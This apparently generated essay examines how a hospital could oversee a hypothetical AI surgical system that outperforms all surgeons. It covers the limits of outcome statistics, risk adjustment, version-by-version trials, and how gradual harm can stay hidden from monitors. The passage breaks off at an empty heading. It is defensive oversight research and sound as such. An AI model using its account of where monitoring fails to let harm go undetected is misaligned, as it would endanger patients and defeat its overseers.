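# Overseeing an AI system that outperforms every expert when outcomes are noisy and delayed: the case of surgery

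## What is the problem, and why look at surgery?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Developers train and check most AI systems against human judgements of good work, either given directly or written into a test. Those judgements become less reliable as the system's skill passes the judge's. Supervisors can partly get around this by looking at results, since someone who cannot follow how a system works may still be able to tell whether things turn out well. But results are hard to interpret when, as in surgery, they depend partly on chance, arrive years after the work and reflect much besides the system.

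Consider a situation that no hospital is in today. A hospital uses an AI system to operate on patients, or to decide who should have which operation, and its patients do better on average than those of any surgeon. The developer now offers a new version and says it is better. The hospital's surgeons can watch the new version operate, but when it cuts where they would not have cut, they cannot tell whether this is an improvement or a mistake. The managers can count deaths and complications, but they would need many patients and perhaps several years to compare the two versions, which may not treat similar patients. If the new version really is better, waiting also means worse outcomes for patients in the meantime.

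### The idea of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) brought the term "scalable oversight" into use, with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the owner would judge the robot by inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The difficulty in this example is the time that judging takes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, shifted the emphasis to the judge's skill. It defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and proposed a way to study it before such systems exist, using non-specialists in the role of the outmatched supervisor.

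A later essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of an early powerful AI system if they spent enough time on it, but that the system will take far too many actions for people to study each one this way. The practical limit is therefore how much time people can spend overseeing each action. The essay also distinguishes oversight that yields too few judgements from oversight whose judgements come too late.

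Much of this fits surgery well. A panel of surgeons could spend a week reviewing the video and records of one operation, but could not do this for ten thousand operations. More money would solve only part of the problem, because five-year survival can't be measured after one year, whatever the budget. And for many individual deaths, no investigation could establish whether the patient would have lived under someone else's care.

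### Noise, delay and confounding

An outcome here means what finally happens to the patient, such as death, the return of a cancer, or the failure of an implant. Noise is the part of the outcome record that comes from chance. If an operation kills 2% of patients in competent hands, a competent surgeon who performs it 100 times a year should expect two deaths a year. But if the deaths are independent, there will be four or more in about 14% of years and none in about 13%. A second surgeon who performs the operation equally often, with a true death rate of 3%, will have two deaths or fewer in about 42% of years. A manager who compares their deaths over a single year will therefore often rank the two surgeons in the wrong order.

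Delay is the time between the work and its outcome. A surgeon who removes a tumour may leave a few malignant cells behind, and the patient still goes home well. The cancer may return two or five years later, or never. This delay is a bigger problem with software than with a human surgeon, whose habits change slowly. If a developer releases a new version every six months, it will have released ten versions before the first has a five-year record, so the hospital will have good evidence about a version only after it has stopped using it.

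Confounding distorts a comparison when something affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare. In surgery this is usually the severity of the illness, because the sickest patients tend to go to particular surgeons. For example, low-risk patients might die in 1% of operations by an AI system and 2% of operations by surgeons, and high-risk patients in 8% and 10%. The system is safer for both groups. But if the hospital sends it the difficult cases, so that 80% of its patients are high-risk compared with 20% of the surgeons' patients, its overall death rate will be 6.6% and theirs 3.6%. A manager who saw only the overall rates would withdraw the safer system. The same manager would keep a dangerous system if easy cases made its overall death rate look low.

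The obvious fix for one of these problems tends to make another worse. Collecting more cases reduces noise, but a hospital has to wait for them, which adds delay. Pooling cases from many hospitals gives results sooner, but it adds confounding because hospitals differ in their patients, nursing and record-keeping. Together, these problems make hidden harm possible, meaning a real worsening of outcomes that the measures in use do not show, or do not show yet.

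### What a supervisor can measure

In 1966, Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of medical care, divided what a supervisor can look at into structure, process and outcome. Health services still use this division. Structure is the conditions in which care takes place, such as the surgeon's training, the equipment and the number of nurses on the ward. Process is what the staff did, for example whether they gave antibiotics before the first incision and whether the surgeon identified the bile duct before cutting. Outcome is what happened to the patient.

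For an AI system, structure would include its training data, the tests it passed before release and the staff available to take over. A hospital can check all this before the first patient arrives, but structure is only weakly related to results, since a well-equipped hospital can still do harm. Process evidence is available the same day, from video, instrument logs and any explanations the system generates. It is also much less noisy than outcomes, because cutting the wrong duct is an error whether or not the patient recovers. But judging process requires knowing what good process looks like, and if a system is more skilled than any surgeon, its departures from accepted technique might be what makes it better. Measuring outcomes doesn't require this knowledge, since a manager with no surgical training can count deaths, but outcomes are noisy, delayed and confounded.

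Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests of AI systems for complex clinical work should cover the process as well as the final answer, including the reasoning, the safety of the steps and the use of resources. This advice is sound as long as experts can still recognise a safe step, but it is harder to follow in the hospital imagined above.

Medicine relies heavily on registries to measure outcomes over years. A registry is a standing database that records every procedure or implant of one kind and follows the patients. Swedish orthopaedic surgeons started one for knee replacements in 1975. A typical entry gives the patient's age and diagnosis, the date, the hospital and the exact model of implant, and the registry's staff later add any repeat operation and the date of death. If a surgeon in one city fits a knee and a surgeon in another has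 to replace it nine years later, the first hospital may have no record of the failure, but a national registry links the two operations. A registry for surgical AI would also need to record the software version, or it would average the results of good and bad versions together.

### How far AI has come

AI systems already outperform physicians on some tests of medical judgement. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has the largest recent lead, with results published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how it works. A single language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second picks the tests that would best tell these apart, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth vetoes expensive tests of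 little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a few sentences about a patient. The system, or a physician taking the same test, could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and released a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case lacked the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper generated a plausible made-up one, because in pilot runs the answer "not available" had revealed which lines of inquiry the published case had not followed. Another model, the judge, compared the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale and counted four or five as correct. Physicians who checked both models flagged eight of 508 gatekeeper responses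 as possibly inappropriate and disagreed with the judge on five of 112 diagnoses.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The researchers drew these cases from de-identified hospital records, according to *SDBench*, the public guide to the benchmark by Nori, Daswani and colleagues.

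These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not show that the tool is better than every expert. The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty and that a hospital would normally pass to specialists. The comparison left out specialist teams, according to EconoTimes. Every case was also a simulation, so the study did not measure the effect on patients. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will next test how well the tool sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms.

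Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had already used real cases from the same hospital in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026. They took the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients and stopped each record at three points: on arrival, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) listed the likely diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told which came from the model, and for the great majority they said they could not tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the model and each physician listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

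| Point in the record | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. By admission, its lead over the first physician was two patients out of 76, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The scoring was also somewhat noisy, since the two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time.

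Brodeur and colleagues also used five written cases to test decisions about treatment, which are closer to a surgeon's work. An earlier preview version of o1 had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional references. In another set of cases, the researchers counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must at least consider, appeared on each list of possible diagnoses made when a patient arrived. The preview version did not do significantly better than the physicians on this measure. This gap in the evidence is important for a supervisor worried about hidden harm, because a system can be right more often on average and still be no safer where an error is fatal. The researchers also caution that they tested text alone and that their cases do not represent decisions about surgery. Although the evaluation was fairly quick, OpenAI had replaced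 the preview version with newer models by the time the paper came out.

Both studies had an answer key, which the supervisor of a surgical system will usually lack. Each diagnostic case has a final diagnosis on file, and a judge of modest skill can compare an answer with it. The record of an operation shows how the patient fared afterward, but not how the same patient would have fared after a different operation.

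In the operating theatre, AI is much less advanced. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) reviews the field. On the da Vinci machines that hospitals use, a surgeon at a console controls the camera and every instrument and remains responsible for the procedure. The most striking result for an autonomous system came in 2025, when researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported on SRT-H, a robot that had learned from videos of surgeons. It carried out the 17 steps of a gallbladder removal, including placing the clips and cutting the tissue, on eight gallbladders outside a living body, and succeeded on all eight. This is a real technical achievement, but eight successes are weak evidence of safety, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still get through eight in a row about one time in twenty. The tissue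 was also dead, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or movement from breathing.

ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals at the University of California San Diego, one by a humanoid robot with a surgeon assisting and one by two humanoid robots. Surgeons guided the robots, so the operations are not evidence that a machine can decide for itself where to cut. A May 2026 review that Nordqvist cites describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as being at an early stage, with the first practical gains expected from assistance such as recognising anatomy and warning of errors. An AI system that outperforms every surgeon is therefore still hypothetical. A system that advises on who should have an operation, and which one, is much closer to what the diagnostic studies have shown.

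### Why surgeons are a useful precedent

People who cannot operate have long supervised surgeons. The patient is asleep during the operation and could not judge the technique if awake. Many hospital managers have never performed surgery, yet they decide which surgeons to employ and when to suspend one. Regulators approve implants that they could neither design nor fit. In Boston in the 1910s, the surgeon Ernest Codman argued that every hospital should follow each patient for long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, ask why. His colleagues did not welcome the idea, but hospitals and governments later adopted much of it. Statisticians have since worked out in detail what people can and cannot learn from records of outcomes.

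Surgery is also a favourable case for judging by results. An operation has a date, a named surgeon and a definite end. Death can be recorded objectively, and in several countries registries have followed patients for decades. The results of an AI system that advises a government or directs a research programme are harder to count, so supervisors in such fields probably cannot hope to do much better than the limits statisticians have found in surgery. Surgeons are also easier to oversee because a manager who doubts a surgeon's results can ask another surgeon of equal skill to review the cases, while there may be nobody able to review the work of a system that outperforms every surgeon. Supervisors would then have to rely more on the outcome record, and how far they can rely on it depends first on the number of patients in it.

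## How many cases does it take to see a difference?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose a hospital investigates every surgeon whose observed death rate exceeds a certain limit. If 20 out of 100 surgeons whose true death rate is triple the average would exceed it, the test has 20% power to detect a tripled death rate, and the hospital would miss the other 80. Power rises with the number of cases, the size of the difference, and the rate of false alarms the hospital accepts.

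A single surgeon usually performs too few operations to reliably reveal a real difference in outcomes. An AI system is easier to judge because supervisors can pool the results of all its copies, but much of this advantage disappears when they ask about one group of patients, a rare disaster or the latest software version.

### Individual surgeons

In June 2013, the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) used published UK data on six procedures from 2010 to 2014 to calculate how likely such figures were to reveal a surgeon with poor results. The last column of the table is the death rate multiplied by the typical caseload, which is a mean for some procedures and a median for others.

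| Procedure | Surgeons | Deaths counted | Death rate | Typical cases per surgeon | Expected deaths per surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or oesophagus cancer surgery | 195 | Within 90 days | 4.5% | 23 | 1.0 |
| Colon cancer surgery | 742 | Within 90 days | 3.0% | 55 | 1.7 |
| Planned aortic aneurysm repair | 417 | Within 30 days | 2.2% | 32 | 0.7 |
| Hip replacement | 1,625 | Within 90 days | 0.4% | 48 | 0.2 |
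| Thyroid removal | 175 | In hospital | 0.08% | 69 | 0.06 |
| Weight-loss (bariatric) surgery | 124 | In hospital | 0.07% | 75 | 0.05 |

For each procedure, the researchers used the national death rate and a standard formula, the Wilson method, to set an upper limit for every possible caseload. They then calculated what share of surgeons with a true death rate of two, three, four or five times the average would exceed the limit.

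The typical colon surgeon did 55 operations over three years, which gave around 20% power to detect a death rate of 9%, three times the national figure. With 200 operations the power would be over 90%, but a surgeon would take about 11 years to do them at that pace. For stomach and oesophagus cancer, 80% power to detect a doubled 90-day death rate would take 300 operations in two years, and the busiest surgeon had done 81. For thyroid and bariatric surgery, a whole career would probably be too short to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average. A thyroid surgeon with that rate would have about a three in four chance of having no deaths in 69 operations.

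The 20% figure for colon surgery partly reflects how strict the alarm is. At 55 cases the Wilson limit is 11.4%, so it takes seven deaths to exceed it, and an average surgeon would have that many only about once in 800 such periods. An alarm at five deaths would catch 56% of surgeons with a 9% death rate. But it would also wrongly flag 2.4% of average surgeons, or about 18 if all 742 were average, and it would miss 77% of surgeons with double the average death rate.

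Harrison and colleagues conclude that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. Suppose one colon surgeon in twenty has triple the average death rate, and a test has 20% power to detect these surgeons. A surgeon who passes still has about a 4% chance of being one of them, down from 5% before the test. In the published UK data, all but one surgeon across the six procedures passed. Such a test would produce roughly that result whether or not some of the surgeons were dangerous.

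Even a perfect record can be misleading. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch (2008) identified American hospitals that had no deaths from a given operation over three years, then compared their death rates in the fourth year with those of other hospitals. For four of the five operations studied, these hospitals did no better than the rest. For pancreatic cancer surgery they did worse, with a death rate of 11.2% against 8.7% elsewhere. The likely explanation is that a hospital that rarely performs an operation can easily go three years without a death, and hospitals with little practice at pancreatic surgery tend to be worse at it.

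Outcome records are more useful where surgeons operate more often. English heart surgeons do around 100 operations a year and bowel cancer surgeons about 10, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Over three years, about three-quarters of heart surgeons did enough operations for the figures to identify poor performance, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons did.

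Another way to gain statistical power is to count something more common than death. Gurusamy, Toon and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, considered a surgeon who removes part of the pancreas from 50 patients a year. If an alarm wrongly flags one average surgeon in a thousand, this surgeon's death rate would have to be more than five times the average of 3.1% to stand out. A complication rate would stand out at only 1.4 times the average of 47%. But complications are a less important measure than deaths, hospitals define them differently, and the usual classifications do not separate a lasting disability from a problem that heals.

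### Luck and skill in the record

Power concerns one test against one level of harm. Reliability is a broader measure of how much of the variation between surgeons' records comes from real differences. John Adams explains it in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, a 2009 tutorial for RAND, an American research organisation. For death rates, the formula is:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + p(1 − p)/n)

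Here σ² is the variance of the surgeons' true death rates, p is the average death rate and n is the number of cases per surgeon. The term p(1 − p)/n is the variance that chance adds. A reliability of 0 means all the observed differences are due to chance, and 1 means they are all real. Real differences can include differences between patients, unless a risk model removes them.

If the average death rate is 3% and surgeons' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, most surgeons' true rates lie between 1% and 5%. Then σ² is 0.0001 and p(1 − p) is 0.0291. With 55 cases per surgeon, chance adds a variance of about 0.00053, roughly five times the variance in true rates, and reliability is about 0.16. With 5,000 cases per surgeon, chance adds about 0.000006 and reliability is about 0.95.

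The assumed spread is plausible. *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection* (Benedetto, Dimagli and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much the odds of death vary between UK surgeons who repair a torn aorta in an emergency. If the odds varied as much for an operation with a 3% death rate, surgeons' death rates would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

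Adams reports a rule of thumb that conclusions about individuals require a reliability of 0.9, while 0.7 to 0.8 is enough for groups. In the colon surgery example, a surgeon would need about 680 operations to reach even 0.7, which would take 37 years at the typical pace. At a reliability of 0.15, a hospital that tried to identify the best quarter of its surgeons would miss 57% of them, and the same calculation applies to the worst quarter.

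Statisticians deal with unreliable records by shrinkage, which moves each surgeon's or hospital's observed rate towards the average. The estimate gives the observed rate a weight equal to its reliability and gives the average the remaining weight. *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) gives the example of a hospital with two deaths in ten pancreatic operations, where the average death rate is 5%. If the reliability is 0.15, the hospital's observed rate of 20% shrinks to about 7% (0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 5%).

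They then tested whether shrinkage improves predictions, using records of older Americans from 2003 and 2004 to forecast deaths in the next two years. When hospitals were ranked on pancreatic surgery without shrinkage, the top fifth went on to have a death rate of 7.6%, compared with 2.7% when they were ranked with it. Most of the improvement came from moving small hospitals with no deaths out of the top group. For heart bypass surgery, which hospitals perform much more often, shrinkage made little difference overall.

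However, shrinkage did not make it easier to identify the worst hospitals. It treats every hospital as average until there is evidence otherwise, which is a generous assumption when looking for hidden harm. Shrinkage is also awkward for a new version of an AI system, because shrinking its results towards the average of earlier versions assumes that it resembles them, which is what the supervisor is trying to find out.

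### Pooling the copies of one system

Supervisors can pool the cases from every copy of the system, because copies of the same software on the same equipment should make the same decisions in the same circumstances. A system working in a hundred hospitals can therefore accumulate 5,000 cases quickly. One surgeon's results, however, are weak evidence about another surgeon, because even surgeons with the same training differ in skill.

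Small differences still require very large numbers. For a trial that compares two versions, the number of patients in each arm is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and the constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test raises a false alarm in 5% of trials if the versions are equally safe. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% takes about 750 patients per arm, and a rise from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300. A rise from 3.0% to 3.3% takes about 53,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. In a trial that size, about 160 more patients would die in the worse version's arm than in the other. These figures assume a single test at the end. A hospital that checks the results as they come in needs different methods.

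A single hospital can't provide that many patients. *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality* compares patients at the largest hospitals in Pennsylvania with similar patients treated at well-resourced hospitals elsewhere. One hospital had a death rate of 2.41% over 4,728 operations, against 2.03% for the comparison patients. The difference of about 18 deaths narrowly missed statistical significance.

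Even a whole country might take years to supply enough cases. If each of the 742 UK colon surgeons did the median number of operations, together they would do about 13,600 a year. Filling both arms of the 3.0% versus 3.3% trial would take nearly eight years, even if every patient took part. A system that worked in several countries would reach the required number of cases sooner. Supervisors could also pool results from different operations, but if results for one operation got worse, the combined figure might not show it.

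### Subgroups and new versions

Driverless cars already provide a large pooled record of this kind. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles in five cities. This is strong evidence about the fleet as a whole. But Waymo says its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a distance over which human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no such crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction in Atlanta only for more common events, such as crashes that set off an airbag.

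Separating results by software version leaves even fewer cases in each group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes over about 116 million driverless miles in less than a year. The data cover four cities and three software versions, which leaves an average of 54 crashes for each combination. Chance alone can move a count of 54 up or down by a quarter.

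A system could be safe for most patients but harmful for the 2% with some unusual anatomy. If 5% of these patients died instead of 3%, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. A trial with 53,000 patients per arm would include about 1,060 patients with this anatomy in each arm, too few to detect the difference with 80% power even if the supervisors knew which group to check. If they didn't know and tested 20 groups separately at the 5% level, they would get one false alarm on average.

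*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) deals with a similar problem in tests of language models. It proposes one test that pools results across all tasks and another that uses the largest drop on any one task. The pooled test works well when a model gets slightly worse at everything, but it can miss a drop on some tasks if results on large tasks are unchanged. Developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can give both versions of a model the same question, whereas a hospital cannot repeat the same operation on the same patient.

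The release of new versions also limits how long supervisors can collect data on each one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings about one version of a model may not hold for the next. If a developer released a new version of a colon surgery system every six months, and every UK patient having the operation in that time joined a trial comparing it with the previous version, each arm would have about 3,400 patients. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the death rate from 3% to about 4.3%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller increase.

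Harmful changes too small to detect individually could add up. If ten versions in a row each raised the death rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would go from 3% to 4%. Detecting the first increase would take about 464,000 patients per arm, but comparing the tenth version with the original would take only 5,300 per arm. Supervisors should therefore keep comparing new versions with a fixed older one as well as with the last release. The drawback is that some patients must still receive the old version, or the hospital must rely on old records from patients who may have been different.

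### Rare disasters and very safe systems

Some failures may be so rare that nobody has seen one yet. If the true rate of a failure is p, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives as the exact upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, the "rule of three". After 3,000 operations without a death, the true death rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%, slightly higher than the UK rate for thyroid surgery. To rule out a catastrophic error that happens once in 100,000 operations, a hospital would need 300,000 operations without one.

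In *How to do it*, an article on difficult thyroid operations, a surgeon uses the rule to estimate the risk of complications that have not yet occurred in the surgeon's own patients. Drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 60 of the 3,000 patients had the unusual anatomy and none of them died, the death rate in that group could still be as high as about 5%. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. If a fault appears only after hospitals install a new type of scanner, thousands of safe operations with the old scanner are no evidence about that fault.

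A clean record is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. A run of 520 tests without harm is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harm is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The same run is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

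The same difficulty will arise as a surgical system improves. Detecting a 10% relative increase in deaths takes about 53,000 patients per arm when the death rate is 3%, but about 550,000 when it is 0.3%. An increase of a fixed size does become easier to detect as the death rate falls. An extra 0.3 percentage points would double a death rate of 0.3%, and detecting that would take only about 7,800 patients per arm. Small improvements are much harder to confirm. Cutting the death rate from 0.3% to 0.27% would save three lives in every 10,000 operations, but showing this would take about half a million patients on each version.

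## Can risk adjustment make the comparison fair?

Even with enough cases to rule out chance, comparing two surgeons' death rates is fair only if their patients were equally likely to die. Risk adjustment tries to correct for differences between patients by comparing each surgeon's deaths with the number expected for patients of the same recorded risk. It works well for large differences that every hospital records in the same way, such as age, but badly when records are incomplete or inconsistent, and worst when the surgeon under review can influence them.

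### From a patient's record to an expected death rate

A risk model is a formula that turns a patient's characteristics into a probability of death. Its developers apply logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to the records of many past operations to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of death. Heart surgeons have used such models since the 1980s. One of the first, the Parsonnet score, adds up points for factors such as age, other illnesses and the urgency of the operation. EuroSCORE, first published in 1999, is now one of the most widely used. The American College of Surgeons runs a broader scheme, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which compares the results of participating hospitals. Woodall, Fogel and Steiner report in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality* that risk models often use 20 to 30 characteristics.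 Statisticians have also built models for complications such as wound infections.

The current version of EuroSCORE comes from Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*. They collected 22,381 heart operations from 43 countries, fitted the model to three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. The formula is:

risk of death = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

Here, s is a constant plus a weight for each of the patient's risk factors. The table shows the calculation for a 70-year-old woman having a planned replacement of one heart valve.

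| Entry in the record | Amount added to s |
|---|---|
| Constant | −5.3245 |
| Age 70 (11 points × 0.0285) | 0.3137 |
| Female | 0.2196 |
| Breathless on light exertion | 0.2958 |
| Moderately reduced kidney function | 0.3036 |
| One major procedure other than a bypass | 0.0062 |
| Total | −4.1856 |

The formula gives her a 1.5% risk of death. Her risk would be 17% if she also had a weakly pumping heart, had undergone heart surgery before and needed the operation as an emergency. These figures describe groups of similar patients, since any one patient either lives or dies.

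Adding up the predicted risks of all a surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. The O/E ratio is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, so a ratio above 1 means more patients died than predicted. Suppose surgeons A and B each operate on 200 patients, some with a 1% risk of death and some with a 10% risk.

| | Patients at 1% | Patients at 10% | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Crude death rate | O/E |
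|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 100 | 100 | 11.0 | 11 | 5.5% | 1.00 |
| Surgeon B | 180 | 20 | 3.8 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.58 |
| Surgeon B, with 40 low-risk patients recorded as high-risk | 140 | 60 | 7.4 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.81 |

B has a lower crude death rate than A but worse results given the patients each treated. Risk adjustment reveals this, although an average surgeon with B's patients would have six or more deaths about 18% of the time by chance alone. In the last row, the same six patients have died, but B now appears better than A.

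### Severity that nobody recorded

A model can adjust only for what is in the record. Nashef and colleagues knew of evidence that a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, helps predict deaths after heart surgery. They left the test out of their model because hospitals had supplied the result for only 7% of patients.

Suppose a model puts a group of patients at 10% risk but ignores frailty, and the true risk is 15% for the frail half and 5% for the others. A surgeon who operated only on the frail patients would have an O/E ratio of 1.5, and an equally skilled surgeon who operated only on the others would have a ratio of 0.5. Unrecorded differences like this may also partly explain why observational studies missed the harm of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* gives the name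 "case-mix adjustment fallacy" to the assumption that any difference left after adjustment must come from the quality of care.

One way to test that assumption is to check whether hospitals with high ratios give worse care. *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care* describes a review of 378 patients who had died of stroke, heart attack or pneumonia. The 11 hospitals with unusually high ratios had followed 31 recommended steps of care as often as hospitals with lower ratios. This suggests that something other than those steps explained the high ratios, perhaps unrecorded severity of illness. But the review is weak evidence that care was equally good, because a hospital can follow every recommended step and still make fatal mistakes in other parts of care.

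### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can also make a comparison less fair than the crude death rates. This happens when a risk factor means different things in different hospitals, which the health researcher Jon Nicholl named the constant risk fallacy. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the problem with two imaginary hospitals that have identical patients and provide identical care. Each treats 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of other illness, and 1,500 patients die in each hospital. Hospital A records the illnesses fully, but Hospital B misses many of them, so a patient who belongs at level 3 is equally likely to be recorded at level 0, 1, 2 or 3. The model predicts 1,500 deaths at A but only 743 at B. On the usual scale for hospitals, which multiplies the O/E ratio by 100, A scores 100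 and B scores 202.

Mohammed and colleagues then looked for this problem in four English hospitals, using the method behind the national league tables. The hospitals' ratios for 2005–06 ranged from 88 to 143. For each risk factor, they tested whether it raised the odds of death by the same amount in every hospital. They found no difference between hospitals for sex or neighbourhood deprivation, and only a slight one for age. The effect of the score for other illnesses did differ in the first two years, but the differences shrank as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that incomplete recording had caused them.

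Emergency admission failed the test in every year. English hospitals had a waiting-time target for emergency departments, and some met it partly by admitting people who were not seriously ill. If a model gives all emergency patients the same severity, it will overestimate the expected deaths in such a hospital. The share of emergency patients whose stay began and ended on the same day ranged from 10% to 20%. The hospital with the highest mortality ratio had the lowest share in all three years, and the hospital with the lowest ratio had the highest share in two of them.

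Mohammed and colleagues concluded that claims linking these ratios to quality of care were "less than credible". That conclusion probably goes too far. A risk factor may also have a stronger effect in one hospital because that hospital treats the affected patients badly, and the test cannot distinguish this from a difference in recording. One of the four hospitals was Mid Staffordshire, with a ratio of 127, and in 2009 the regulator called its care "appalling". The problem may be small in most hospitals. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out other illnesses changed the ratio by more than five points in only 16% of hospital trusts.

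But the ratio was not a reliable guide to Mid Staffordshire either. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that, at about the time of the regulator's verdict, the company that published the league tables named Mid Staffordshire one of the five most improved hospitals of the previous three years. So although a high ratio is a good reason to inspect a hospital, inspectors shouldn't stop just because the ratio falls.

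### Models that go out of date

As surgery improves, a model fitted to old operations starts to predict too many deaths. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to the original EuroSCORE model, using data from 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By 2011 the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, but the prediction had risen to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients.

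By 2011 the average O/E ratio was therefore 0.37. If a surgeon's patients had typical risks but died at twice the national rate, the surgeon's ratio would have been 0.74, which looks 26% better than expected. The model's predictions were much too high, but it still ranked patients well. It showed no steady decline over the decade on the usual test of accuracy, which is whether patients who die had higher predicted risks than those who survive.

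A hospital's apparent performance can therefore depend on which version of a model it uses, and a hospital that chooses the version after seeing its results can pick one that makes it look better. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II in a single-centre, contemporary cardiac surgical cohort* reports that 3.65% of patients died. The two original versions of EuroSCORE predicted 5.14% and 6.60%, and EuroSCORE II predicted 3.51%. The hospital had 29% or 45% fewer deaths than the older versions predicted, but about as many as EuroSCORE II predicted.

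To keep the model current, statisticians can refit it every few years or update it continuously, as *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) recommends. The EuroSCORE team is preparing a third version for this reason. But refitting can hide harm, because it sets the total number of expected deaths equal to the number that occurred in the new data. If every hospital adopted the same AI system and the system raised the death rate by a fifth, the national O/E ratio would return to 1 at the next refit. Supervisors should therefore also keep a model from before the system arrived, and investigate if the two models' predictions increasingly differ. The difference could still have other causes, such as a change in anaesthesia or in how hospitals record illness.

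### Changing the record

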